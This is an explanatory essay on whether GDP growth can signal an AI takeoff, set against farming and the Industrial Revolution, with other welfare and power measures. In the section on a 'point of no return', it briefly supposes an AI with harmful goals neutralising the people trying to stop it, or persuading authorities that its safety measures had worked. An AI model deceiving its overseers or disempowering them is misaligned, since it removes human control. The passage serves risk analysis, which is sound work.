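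Christiano expects a slow takeoff because very powerful AI should arrive before incredibly powerful AI. The weaker systems might produce GDP growth of 50 percent a year, and he thinks growth would probably take years to rise from there to 100 percent. AI would therefore have changed the world a great deal before the most powerful systems arrived.

AI Impacts applied a general form of this test to the past, looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one such case between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, but both are weak evidence of sudden change because they depend on very rough population estimates. The Industrial Revolution was not among the cases it found, so it counts as slow by this test.

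### Why use GDP at all?

Growth figures are public, and a large change in them is hard to fake. An AI company can choose which test results to publish, and a government might exaggerate its own growth, but neither could easily invent a doubling of world output. Growth figures also allow a comparison with earlier transitions, which AI benchmarks do not.

GDP growth also requires people to use a technology and get something from it. The economist Anton Korinek, who works at Anthropic, says in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that however impressive AI is, it has no economic impact if nobody uses it. Christiano also considers output a good indicator of other large effects, including military advantage. Trammell thinks GDP is a poor measure of prosperity, but tentatively accepts GDP growth as a proxy for how fast the world feels like it is changing,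 as long as people's spending roughly reflects what they pay attention to.

One objection to Christiano's test is that steady progress in AI could still produce a sudden jump in GDP. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a scenario in which a small AI sector grows faster than the rest of the economy. The sector barely affects total GDP until it is nearly as large as everything else combined, and then it quickly makes up most of it.

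Whether this happens depends on how quickly the AI sector grows, as a reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows. Suppose AI can replace people completely, so that total output is human output plus AI output. The next table assumes that human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | – |
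| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

If AI output tripled every year while human output stayed constant, total output would almost double in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and a little growth in human output would complete the four-year doubling. If AI output grew tenfold every year, the total would rise by only about 12 percent in those four years. Christiano's test therefore separates slow from fast takeoff at roughly a tripling of AI output each year, at least while AI and people are perfect substitutes.

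### Could the decisive events come first?

Kokotajlo thinks GDP is the wrong thing to watch for anyone concerned about the dangers of AI. He thinks they should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. The AI abilities that would speed up the economy may not be the ones that could lead to a point of no return, and the delays before each effect may differ too. Unless the abilities and delays are closely linked, the two events could come years apart, in either order. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the point of no return might come first, though he doesn't claim to know that it would.

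- Cost. To speed up the whole economy, AI probably has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run could not do that, but it could be the power behind a political faction.
- Time. Faster growth requires new products, tests and factories, and established firms may resist. Politics and war can move faster. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
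- A low bar. An AI with harmful goals would not need an army if it could neutralise the people trying to stop it. It might only have to persuade the authorities that its safety measures had worked, when many respected people already believed so.
- Secrecy. In a cold war, governments might keep the best AI for themselves, so that it adds little to the market economy.

He also compares predicting AI from GDP trends, using curves like Roodman's, to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperatures, since both predict a cause from its effect.

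Kokotajlo's main historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. World GDP growth did not pick up much until around 1850. If AI resembles the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, similar struggles for power could be over before GDP accelerates. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy.

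Christiano replied that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by 1700. In the figures he used, Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39 percent between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76 percent between 1700 and 1820. The world's population grew by about 0.09 percent a year between 1000 and 1500. Kokotajlo agreed that the most advanced countries are a better guide than the world total, and that the example supported his argument less than he had thought. He still maintains that by the time anyone could have recognised the acceleration, non-Europeans had little chance of reversing the outcome.

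Christiano also expects companies to develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier inventions, so each generation of AI should have time to affect the economy before a much better one arrives. Others object that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be catastrophic, so GDP growth should accelerate somewhat before any catastrophe. Kokotajlo answers that a noticeable acceleration might require automating perhaps 30 percent of human tasks, and those tasks could easily include enough to cause a point of no return. His argument depends on the 30 percent figure, which is a guess.

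Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expects growth to stay ordinary until a superintelligent AI kills everyone. If he is right, output would never double in a year, so Christiano's test would never apply.

GDP could also stay low for less dramatic reasons. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* points out that governments might keep AI from transforming housing or medicine, two large parts of the economy. Very capable AI could then exist for years without making most people rich.

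Kokotajlo's argument is a convincing warning against using GDP as an alarm. AI has recently helped to solve famous mathematical problems while world growth has stayed at its average, which supports part of his argument. But this shows only that AI's abilities can advance before output does, which Christiano could accept, and not that the most dangerous abilities will arrive before the most profitable ones.

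### When automation makes growth explode

In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would very probably make growth as fast as these definitions require if machines could replace workers almost everywhere.

Today machines mostly need workers. A firm that buys more trucks without hiring drivers delivers little more. If machines could do all the work, output would be

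*Y* = *A* × *K* + *B* × *L*

where *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of workers, and *A* and *B* are what each machine and each worker produces. Machines could then build more machines without waiting for more people. If each one produced goods worth its own cost every year, and its owners reinvested 30 percent of that, the number of machines would grow by 30 percent a year, before wear. With better technology, *A* would rise and growth would accelerate.

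Land and other natural resources could slow this down, because machines can't make more of them. Suppose they always receive a fixed share of income, and call the remaining share, which goes to inputs that can multiply, *m*. With productivity growth of *g*, long-run output growth is

*g* / (1 − *m*)

The table below assumes that productivity grows 1 percent a year. The first row resembles today's economy with a constant workforce, where only capital can multiply.

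| Share of income going to inputs that can multiply | Output growth per year |
|---|---|
| 33% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 20% |

Less than 5 percent of income now goes to natural resources, so full automation could bring the economy to about the last row. A resource that production needs in nearly fixed amounts would be a tighter limit, because its share of income would rise as everything else became plentiful. Trammell and Korinek doubt that any resource will impose such a limit soon. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

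Tasks that only people can do would also limit output. Imagine that output requires 100 equally important tasks in fixed proportions. If machines take over 90 of them, all the workers can move to the other ten, and output can rise at most tenfold. If machines take over 99, it can rise a hundredfold. Output may grow rapidly until it reaches that limit, but it then stops growing unless workers become more productive or machines take over the last task.

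The effects of automating research but not production are less certain. More research speeds up progress, but each advance tends to make the next one harder. Economists compare these two effects with a ratio. If research runs on machines whose number grows with the economy, progress accelerates when the ratio is above 1. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for the economy as a whole. The ratio may be about 5 for computer chips, assuming that progress in other industries contributed nothing, and it also appears to be above 1 for AI software. Even with a ratio above 1, progress could slow if experiments have to be run one after another or if researchers need data that only a growing economy can supply.

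### Anthropic's scenarios and Coyle's reply

Most of the recent forecasts cover the next few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), produced for Anthropic, models the American economy up to 2030. It gives no probabilities for its three scenarios. In the model, the economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
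| Share of all tasks within AI's reach in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Doubling time at that rate | 29 years | 13 years | 4.5 years |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

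In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. But even if the whole world grew as fast as the United States does in that scenario, growth would be below Cotra's 20 percent, and output would take slightly more than four years to double.

The figure could be higher than 15.4 percent, because the model leaves out advances in robotics and much of the feedback by which AI could speed up its own development. The result also depends on how easily firms can get more capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP is only 21 percent higher than without AI if capital is much harder to expand than Korinek and colleagues assume, and 43 percent higher if firms can get unlimited capital at today's rate of return.

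Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. They ran each complete set of answers through the model. The median result was 5.3 percent growth in 2030, close to the substantial scenario, but the middle half of results ranged from about 3 to 10 percent.

Other projections vary at least as much. Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread adoption could raise world GDP by 7 percent over ten years, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). That is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. At the high end, *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) describes a simulation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18 percent a year and wages fall by about 85 percent.

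In December 2026, Diane Coyle responded to the Anthropic scenarios in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*. She objects that nearly all economic studies of AI are about how much more people could produce, and few consider what they would want the extra output for. Within 50 years of 1450, printing presses were producing millions of books a year, compared with perhaps 50,000 manuscripts before. A scribe in 1450 might have predicted that printing would become the main source of growth, but it is now about 0.5 percent of British GDP, and electricity generation is about 2 percent. Coyle expects AI's share to fall in the same way as its products become cheap and people spend more on other things, such as human relationships and handmade goods.

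Coyle's examples show that a technology can be indispensable and still contribute little to current growth, but not that total growth must stay low. When books and light became cheap, people spent the savings on other goods, many of which also improved quickly. AI's falling share of spending would hold growth back only if people shifted their spending to things that machines could not make or that people did not want made by machines.

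### Even odds of less than a tenfold rise

Trammell gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply will permanently hold back growth before it has risen tenfold. His candidates include natural resources, historical artefacts, unspoilt beaches, clear flight paths for private jets and "the human touch".

In the other two thirds of cases, machines automate everything that matters for growth. Trammell's central guess for the peak growth rate is then about a million to ten million times today's. He bases it partly on octopuses, some of which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, as a sign of how fast well-designed machines might copy themselves. But he is very unsure, and leaves a one in four chance that growth would still peak at no more than ten times today's rate, for example because AI also creates many new goods whose production improves slowly. The total is

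1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

Cotra's threshold is also ten times today's growth. Trammell's estimate therefore implies an even chance that AI never clearly pushes growth past it, and the outcomes where it doesn't include some in which machines can do every job.

These odds are one economist's judgement, and nobody can check them against past cases. They are still a good reason to doubt that a large change must bring a tenfold acceleration.

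### Nordhaus's tests

Other signs might appear before growth rises. In 2021 William Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether an "economic singularity", or explosion in growth, was approaching, and concluded that it was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses three of them in its monthly tracker, *Tracking the economic singularity*, which Trammell helps to run.

| Nordhaus's sign of approaching explosive growth | Treatment in the Stanford tracker |
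|---|---|
| Machines can easily replace workers | Left out, because regular estimates are hard to make |
| Productivity growth rises | Included |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Included |
| Capital grows faster than output | Left out, because the ratio could move either way |
| Computers and software make up more of all capital | Included |
| Official accounts miss more productivity growth | Left out for now, for lack of regular estimates |

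The fourth test is ambiguous because the ratio of equipment to output could rise and then fall. Firms may build up equipment before it becomes very productive, which would raise the ratio. In an automated economy, each machine would eventually produce more, which would lower it.

The tracker adds other measures, such as output growth, interest rates and electricity generation. Interest rates should rise if people expect to be much richer, because they then have less reason to save. Another measure is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to capital rather than workers, counted across the whole supply chain. If capital received all of it, machines would be making machines with no human labour, which is the process behind explosive growth in Trammell and Korinek's review. Capital's share is flat or slightly falling.

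The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates seven of the 12 indicators as neutral, three as mild evidence of a takeoff and two as strong evidence. It sees no decisive evidence overall. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, and both continue upward trends that began long before recent AI. The method compares current values with what one would expect if each trend had stopped in 2010, so an indicator can be rated "strong" just because its earlier trend continued.

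Some high readings would also occur by chance. An indicator counts as mild evidence if it is between the 80th and 95th percentiles of its expected range, and as strong evidence above that. If nothing unusual were happening, about 1.8 of the 12 indicators would count as mild evidence and 0.6 as strong. The actual total of five is higher than the expected 2.4, but old trends explain part of the excess.

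### What a rise in growth would show

Sustained world GDP growth of 20 or 30 percent a year would be very strong evidence of a large change. The world economy has never grown nearly that fast, and Kokotajlo can think of nothing except AI that is likely to cause such growth in the next couple of decades. A few years of 5 percent growth in the United States would be much weaker evidence, because the country grew at about that rate in the late 1990s, and a construction boom or a recovery from a recession can also raise growth.

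Even explosive GDP growth would not show who was benefiting. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP is a third higher than it would have been without AI, but total labour income is almost unchanged, so nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital. Explosive growth also would not show that people still controlled the systems producing it.

### What its absence would show

Steady growth is weaker evidence of a small change than faster growth is of a large one. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to bring a large or a small change. They also think that by some date a large change would have a 50 percent chance of raising growth tenfold, and a small one a 1 percent chance. If growth does rise tenfold, the probability of a large change rises from 50 to 98 percent. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to about 34 percent.

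How good a test GDP growth is depends heavily on the date. People have told Kokotajlo that anyone who gives transformative AI a 50 percent chance by 2032 should give almost the same chance to 8 percent world growth by 2025. World growth in 2025 was 3.4 percent. This counts against a long, gradual acceleration beginning before 2025, but much less against a later or more sudden one. In Anthropic's model, the three scenarios are nearly identical until mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. Trammell and Korinek write that if AI first automates research, theory predicts very little warning in ordinary economic data.

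If firms used capable AI widely for several years and GDP growth did not rise, that would be good evidence against a large effect on output as GDP measures it. But it would not be strong evidence that the danger had passed, because growth is also ordinary before the point of no return in most of Kokotajlo's scenarios.

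## What else could measure a technological transition?

Economists and historians have proposed several alternatives to GDP. Some try to measure how well people live, based on what they would pay to avoid an early death or on how long they live and how much they work. Others measure energy, weapons or bone length, which can be compared without prices. These measures do not all rank farming and industry in the same order.

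### What people will pay to stay alive

Trammell and Jones infer living standards from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the money people will give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept $1,370 less in pay for a job with a risk of death that is lower by 1 in 10,000. Together they give up $13.7 million, and on average one fewer of them dies, so the VSL is $13.7 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation now uses.

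Let *W* be lifetime utility, the total benefit a person expects from the rest of their life, and let *U*′ be the benefit from spending one more dollar. A worker who takes the safer job gives up 1,370 × *U*′ and gains *W*/10,000. If the trade is only just worth making, the two are equal, so

*W* = VSL × *U*′

Nobody can observe *U*′, but its growth rate follows from how people save. A dollar saved today becomes 1 + *i* dollars next year, where *i* is the interest rate. People are also somewhat impatient, and discount next year's benefits at a rate *ρ*. If they save until a dollar is worth the same to them spent now or later, then

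*U*′ today = *U*′ next year × (1 + *i*) / (1 + *ρ*)

so *U*′ grows by about *ρ* − *i* a year. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, which gives

growth of *W* = growth of VSL + *ρ* − *i*

In the United States between 1940 and 2024, the value of a statistical life (VSL) grew by 6.0 percent a year and the interest rate averaged 4.7 percent. Trammell and Jones set the rate of time preference, *ρ*, at 1 percent, so lifetime utility grew by 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3 percent a year, or 6.9-fold over the 84 years.

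These figures are in current dollars. Inflation raises both the VSL and the interest rate, so it cancels out, and nobody has to choose a price index. GDP-B adds missing goods one at a time, but the VSL reflects everything that makes people want to go on living, including new goods, political freedom and a good climate. The zero point is being dead, so it makes sense to speak of a sevenfold rise.

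Consumption per person grew by about 2 percent a year, or more than fivefold over the same period. Trammell and Jones report that this growth only about doubles lifetime utility under conventional methods, which are based on the assumption that an extra dollar matters less to richer people. One explanation for the larger gain in the VSL calculation is that new goods have raised the limit on how much people can benefit from spending.

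But the result depends heavily on the interest rate. The 4.7 percent is already one percentage point above the rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt. Investors accept a low return on these bills because they are safe and easy to sell. The next table shows the results at other rates in a second version of the calculation, which assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income.

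| Interest rate | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| 1 point higher (baseline) | 5.1 |
| 2 points higher | 2.2 |
| 3 points higher | about 1 |
| 4 points higher | 0.4 |

Using a rate four percentage points above the bill rate turns the fivefold gain into a fall of more than half. In the first version, the same rate gives 6.0 + 1 − 7.7 = −0.7 percent a year, or a total fall of about 44 percent. Shares have returned much more than Treasury bills, but part of that return is compensation for risk, and Trammell and Jones are still working out how to handle risk.

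The timing of the gains is also odd. Lifetime utility grew by 10.1 percent a year in the 1940s and 7.4 percent in the 1960s, then shrank by 0.5 percent a year from 1980 to 2024, for a total decline of about a fifth. The decline may come mostly from a difference in method, because the VSL figures up to 1980 are Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn's estimates from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, while the 2024 figure is the government's.

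The VSL method avoids some of GDP's most serious faults, but its estimates are too unreliable for us to tell how misleading GDP is. It also can't be used to compare farming with industry, because there are no records of how much extra pay early farmers would have accepted to do a more dangerous job.

### Adding health, leisure and equality to consumption

Charles Jones had earlier worked on a more direct measure with the economist Peter Klenow. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, imagine someone who will live a whole life in some country without knowing in advance whether they will be rich or poor, overworked or idle, or dead at thirty. They ask what fraction of American consumption would make such a life in the United States exactly as good as one in the other country. In its simplest form, the answer *λ* is

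log *λ* = *u* × (*e* − *e*ᵤₛ)/*e*ᵤₛ + log(*c*/*c*ᵤₛ) + (*v* − *v*ᵤₛ) − ½(*σ*² − *σ*²ᵤₛ)

Here *e* is life expectancy, *u* is the value of a year of life in the other country, *c* is average consumption, *v* is the benefit from leisure, and *σ* measures how unequal consumption is. Inequality lowers welfare because a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one.

In 2005, French GDP per person was 67 percent of the American figure, and consumption per person was 60 percent. But the French lived to 80.1 on average, compared with 77.4 for Americans, and worked 535 hours a year per person, compared with 877. The full calculation uses household surveys and adds the effects one at a time.

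| Included in the comparison | France as a percentage of the United States |
|---|---|
| GDP per person | 67 |
| Smaller share of output consumed | 58 |
| Longer lives | 67 |
| More leisure | 73 |
| More equal consumption | 81 |
| More equal working hours | 92 |

The value in the second row is slightly below 60 because the full calculation covers a person's whole life and includes growth and discounting. Most of the gap in GDP per person disappears once we count the other differences.

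Most poorer countries fall further behind the United States in welfare than in income. South Africa had 16 percent of American income but 7 percent of American welfare, because of short lives and high inequality. Even so, welfare and GDP per person are correlated at 0.98 across the 13 countries with detailed data. The typical gap between them is about 35 percent, which matters a great deal for France but little in a group of countries whose incomes differ more than 64-fold.

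Welfare also grew faster than income between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, at 3.1 percent a year compared with 2.1 percent. Longer lives account for most of the difference. The size of this effect depends on the value of a year of life, which Jones and Klenow set so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million. Their measure leaves out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom.

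This measure would be hard to extend to the ancient world, even with good data. In the formula, a year of life is worth less to someone who consumes less. So a life expectancy of 50 lowers welfare in Malawi by 32 percent, while a life expectancy of 61 lowers it by 43 percent in South Africa, which is richer. If leisure is left out, a year is worth nothing to someone who consumes about 1/150 as much as the average American did in 2007. Maddison's subsistence income is only about twice that level, so even large changes in the health of foragers or early farmers would hardly change their measured welfare.

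Economic historians have similarly combined wages, health, inequality and working time to measure welfare in industrialising Britain. According to AIER, an American economic research institute, Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong found that welfare rose by 39 percent between 1800 and 1850, while GDP per person rose by 32 percent. The Economic History Society's *British wellbeing 1780-1850* describes how better health and higher incomes alternately raised wellbeing, until worsening health in the 1840s stopped the improvement.

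### Energy and weapons

The historian Ian Morris built an index of social development that goes back to 14,000 BC. In *Social Development* (2010), he defines the term as a group's ability to master its surroundings and get things done. He scores it on the energy each person captures, the size of the largest city, war-making capacity and information technology. He stresses that a high score doesn't mean people are happier or better.

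The index covers only the most developed part of each region. Its "Western" series moves from south-west Asia to the central Mediterranean under Rome, then to Britain and France in 1800 and the United States in 2000. The index shows how developed the leading society was, and would overstate worldwide change if most people lagged behind.

Energy capture includes food, animal feed, fuel and raw materials.

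| Year | Energy per person per day (kilocalories) | War-making capacity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 5,000 | 0 |
| 5000 BC | 8,000 | 0 |
| AD 1 | 31,000 | 0.12 |
| 1700 | 32,000 | 0.35 |
| 1800 | 38,000 | 0.50 |
| 1900 | 92,000 | 5 |
| 2000 | 230,000 | 250 |

Energy per person rose 6.2-fold between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and 6.1-fold between 1800 and 2000. By this measure, the two transitions were about the same size. But De Long's estimate of output per head, which he inferred from population growth, barely rose during the first transition.

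Morris thinks economists miss the earlier rise because they concentrate on food. People can't eat much more than 3,000 kilocalories a day for long without becoming ill, but they can always use more fuel, cloth and building material. He therefore rejects Gregory Clark's claim that the average person was no better off in 1800 than in 100,000 BC.

Still, the energy figures are weak evidence that farmers lived better. They include what an ox eats while pulling a plough, which is as much an input to farming as a benefit. Morris says that combining the ancient evidence takes "constant guesswork". The figures also don't account for efficiency. Someone who replaces candles with a fluorescent bulb uses less energy but gets far more light.

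War-making capacity is closer to what people mean by power. Morris bases it on the number of fighters, the range and force of their weapons, and how fast they can move and resupply. Industry raised it far more than farming did. It rose 500-fold between 1800 and 2000, and 50-fold in the twentieth century alone. World output, without the adjustment for new goods, rose 19-fold in that century.

Morris calls the 50-fold figure a "guesstimate" and thinks 100-fold is just as plausible. Some of the underlying changes are easier to measure. The US Eighth Air Force dropped 700,000 tons of explosive on Germany in three years, while in 1961 the Soviet Union tested a single bomb with the force of at least 50 million tons. Military power can also be much less equal than output. In 2000, Americans captured about twice as much energy per person as the Japanese, but Morris gives the West 20 times the war-making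 capacity of the East.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use nuclear weapons as an example of a technology that changed one important part of life without spreading through the economy. They count a change as transformative if people could not practically reverse it. Unlike GDP growth, this test includes the invention of nuclear weapons and excludes a brief boom. But the test doesn't rank farming and industry, because both pass.

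The sum of Morris's four scores rises 7.9-fold between 10,000 BC and AD 1 and 18-fold between 1800 and 2000. These figures are close to the 7.7-fold and 22-fold rises in De Long's index of income and population. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Morris's totals depend on how he weights the four traits. He allows each trait a maximum of 250 points in 2000. War-making and information technology were at their peak then, so they add almost nothing to the totals for earlier periods, and energy alone makes up 78 percent of the score for AD 1.

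If the four traits instead had equal weight in 1800, the total would have risen about 350-fold by 2000. Choosing these weights is the same problem as choosing between early and late prices for GDP. A measure without prices still needs weights unless it tracks only one thing.

Morris argues that his totals are probably within 10 percent of the truth, because larger errors would contradict what historians know about the relative positions of East and West. That is a reasonable check on the ranking of societies, but it can't show that the weights are right.

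### Were early farmers less healthy than foragers?

Height and life expectancy need neither prices nor weights, and archaeologists can estimate height from bones thousands of years old.

Work in the 1980s found that people became shorter and had more bone disease when they took up farming. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that later studies have largely confirmed this, and attributes the decline to a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine and the spread of infections in permanent settlements. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses, from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. In some places, however, height stayed the same or rose.

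The decline in height could be large and last a long time. *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* reports a particularly marked fall in South Asia, where men became about 9 cm shorter. De Long's 15 cm drop between late foragers and later preindustrial men therefore looks too large for a world average. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

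Farming may not explain all of the decline in body size. Jay Stock, one of the researchers on that study, later worked on *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023). He says in Western University's *Milk consumption increased ancient human body size, finds study* (2023) that people were already getting smaller before they farmed, after the coldest part of the last ice age. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* reports the same pattern in many regions. The choice of baseline matters here too, since farming looks worse when farmers are compared with the tall hunters of the ice age than with the last foragers before them. Most of the skeletons in Stock's study are European, so the pattern elsewhere is less certain.

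Shorter people were also not necessarily poorer. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that farmers' bodies put less energy into growth because women had more children at shorter intervals. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* proposes that early farming populations grew 1 to 2 percent a year, doubling every 35 to 70 years, until death rates rose to match birth rates. Total output could therefore grow very fast while children became less healthy.

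Life expectancy gives a less gloomy picture than height. Recent hunter-gatherers have lived about 30 years on average, according to *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*, and historians estimate 25 to 30 years for the preindustrial world. *Human uniqueness?* finds slightly higher life expectancy in small-scale societies that do not live by foraging than in those that do, though the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.056). These societies are recent and may be a poor guide to the first farmers. The evidence fits anything from a small loss to a small gain from farming, but rules out an improvement like the one that followed industrialisation.

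### The measures side by side

Luke Muehlhauser wrote *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* while looking for developments that might matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. It compares six measures between 1000 BC and 2000: life expectancy, GDP per person, extreme poverty, the share of people living in democracies, and Morris's figures for energy and war-making. All six turn sharply upward after 1800. Average life expectancy varied by perhaps 5 years before industrialization, then rose by about 36. Curing every cancer would add less than 3 years to life expectancy in the United States.

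He also found no earlier turning point of similar size in either direction. Even the Black Death, which he estimates killed almost 10 percent of the world's people, had no lasting effect on these measures. His companion post, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, sums up recorded history as awful for a very long time until the Industrial Revolution. The jump is still visible on a logarithmic scale, so it isn't just a product of how he drew the chart.

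However, the six curves are not independent pieces of evidence. Because he lacked data, Muehlhauser drew life expectancy and poverty before industrialization as smooth, nearly flat lines, and set democracy at zero before 1800. The sharp rise afterwards is well documented, but the flatness before it is partly an assumption.

Starting in 1000 BC also leaves out the beginning of farming, which Muehlhauser calls perhaps the best contender for a change of comparable size. The next table includes it.

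| Measure | 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 1800 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| World GDP, without new goods | 50-fold | 59-fold |
| GDP per person, without new goods | 1.2-fold | 8.5-fold |
| Energy per person, leading Western region | 6.2-fold | 6.1-fold |
| War-making capacity, leading Western region | from about zero to 0.12 points | from 0.5 to 250 points |
| Life expectancy | little change from about 30 years | from at most 30 to about 66 years |
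| Height | fell in most regions studied | rose |

Farming's impact looks almost as large as industry's when measured by total GDP or energy per person. Industry's impact looks far larger when measured by GDP per person, war-making capacity or life expectancy, and farming looks like a step backwards when measured by people's height. Cold Takes guesses that life became noticeably worse with farming, partly because more people lived under strict hierarchies or in slavery.

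The measures agree much more about speed, since every measure in the table changed faster after 1800. Energy per person, for example, grew by about 0.02 percent a year in the earlier period and 0.9 percent in the later one.

Muehlhauser leaves out happiness and friendship because nobody measured them until recently. He isn't sure that happiness rose as much as the other measures did. He also wanted to include the share of people who were enslaved, but could not find enough data. From what he read, he suspects that this share did not follow the other curves until about 1900.
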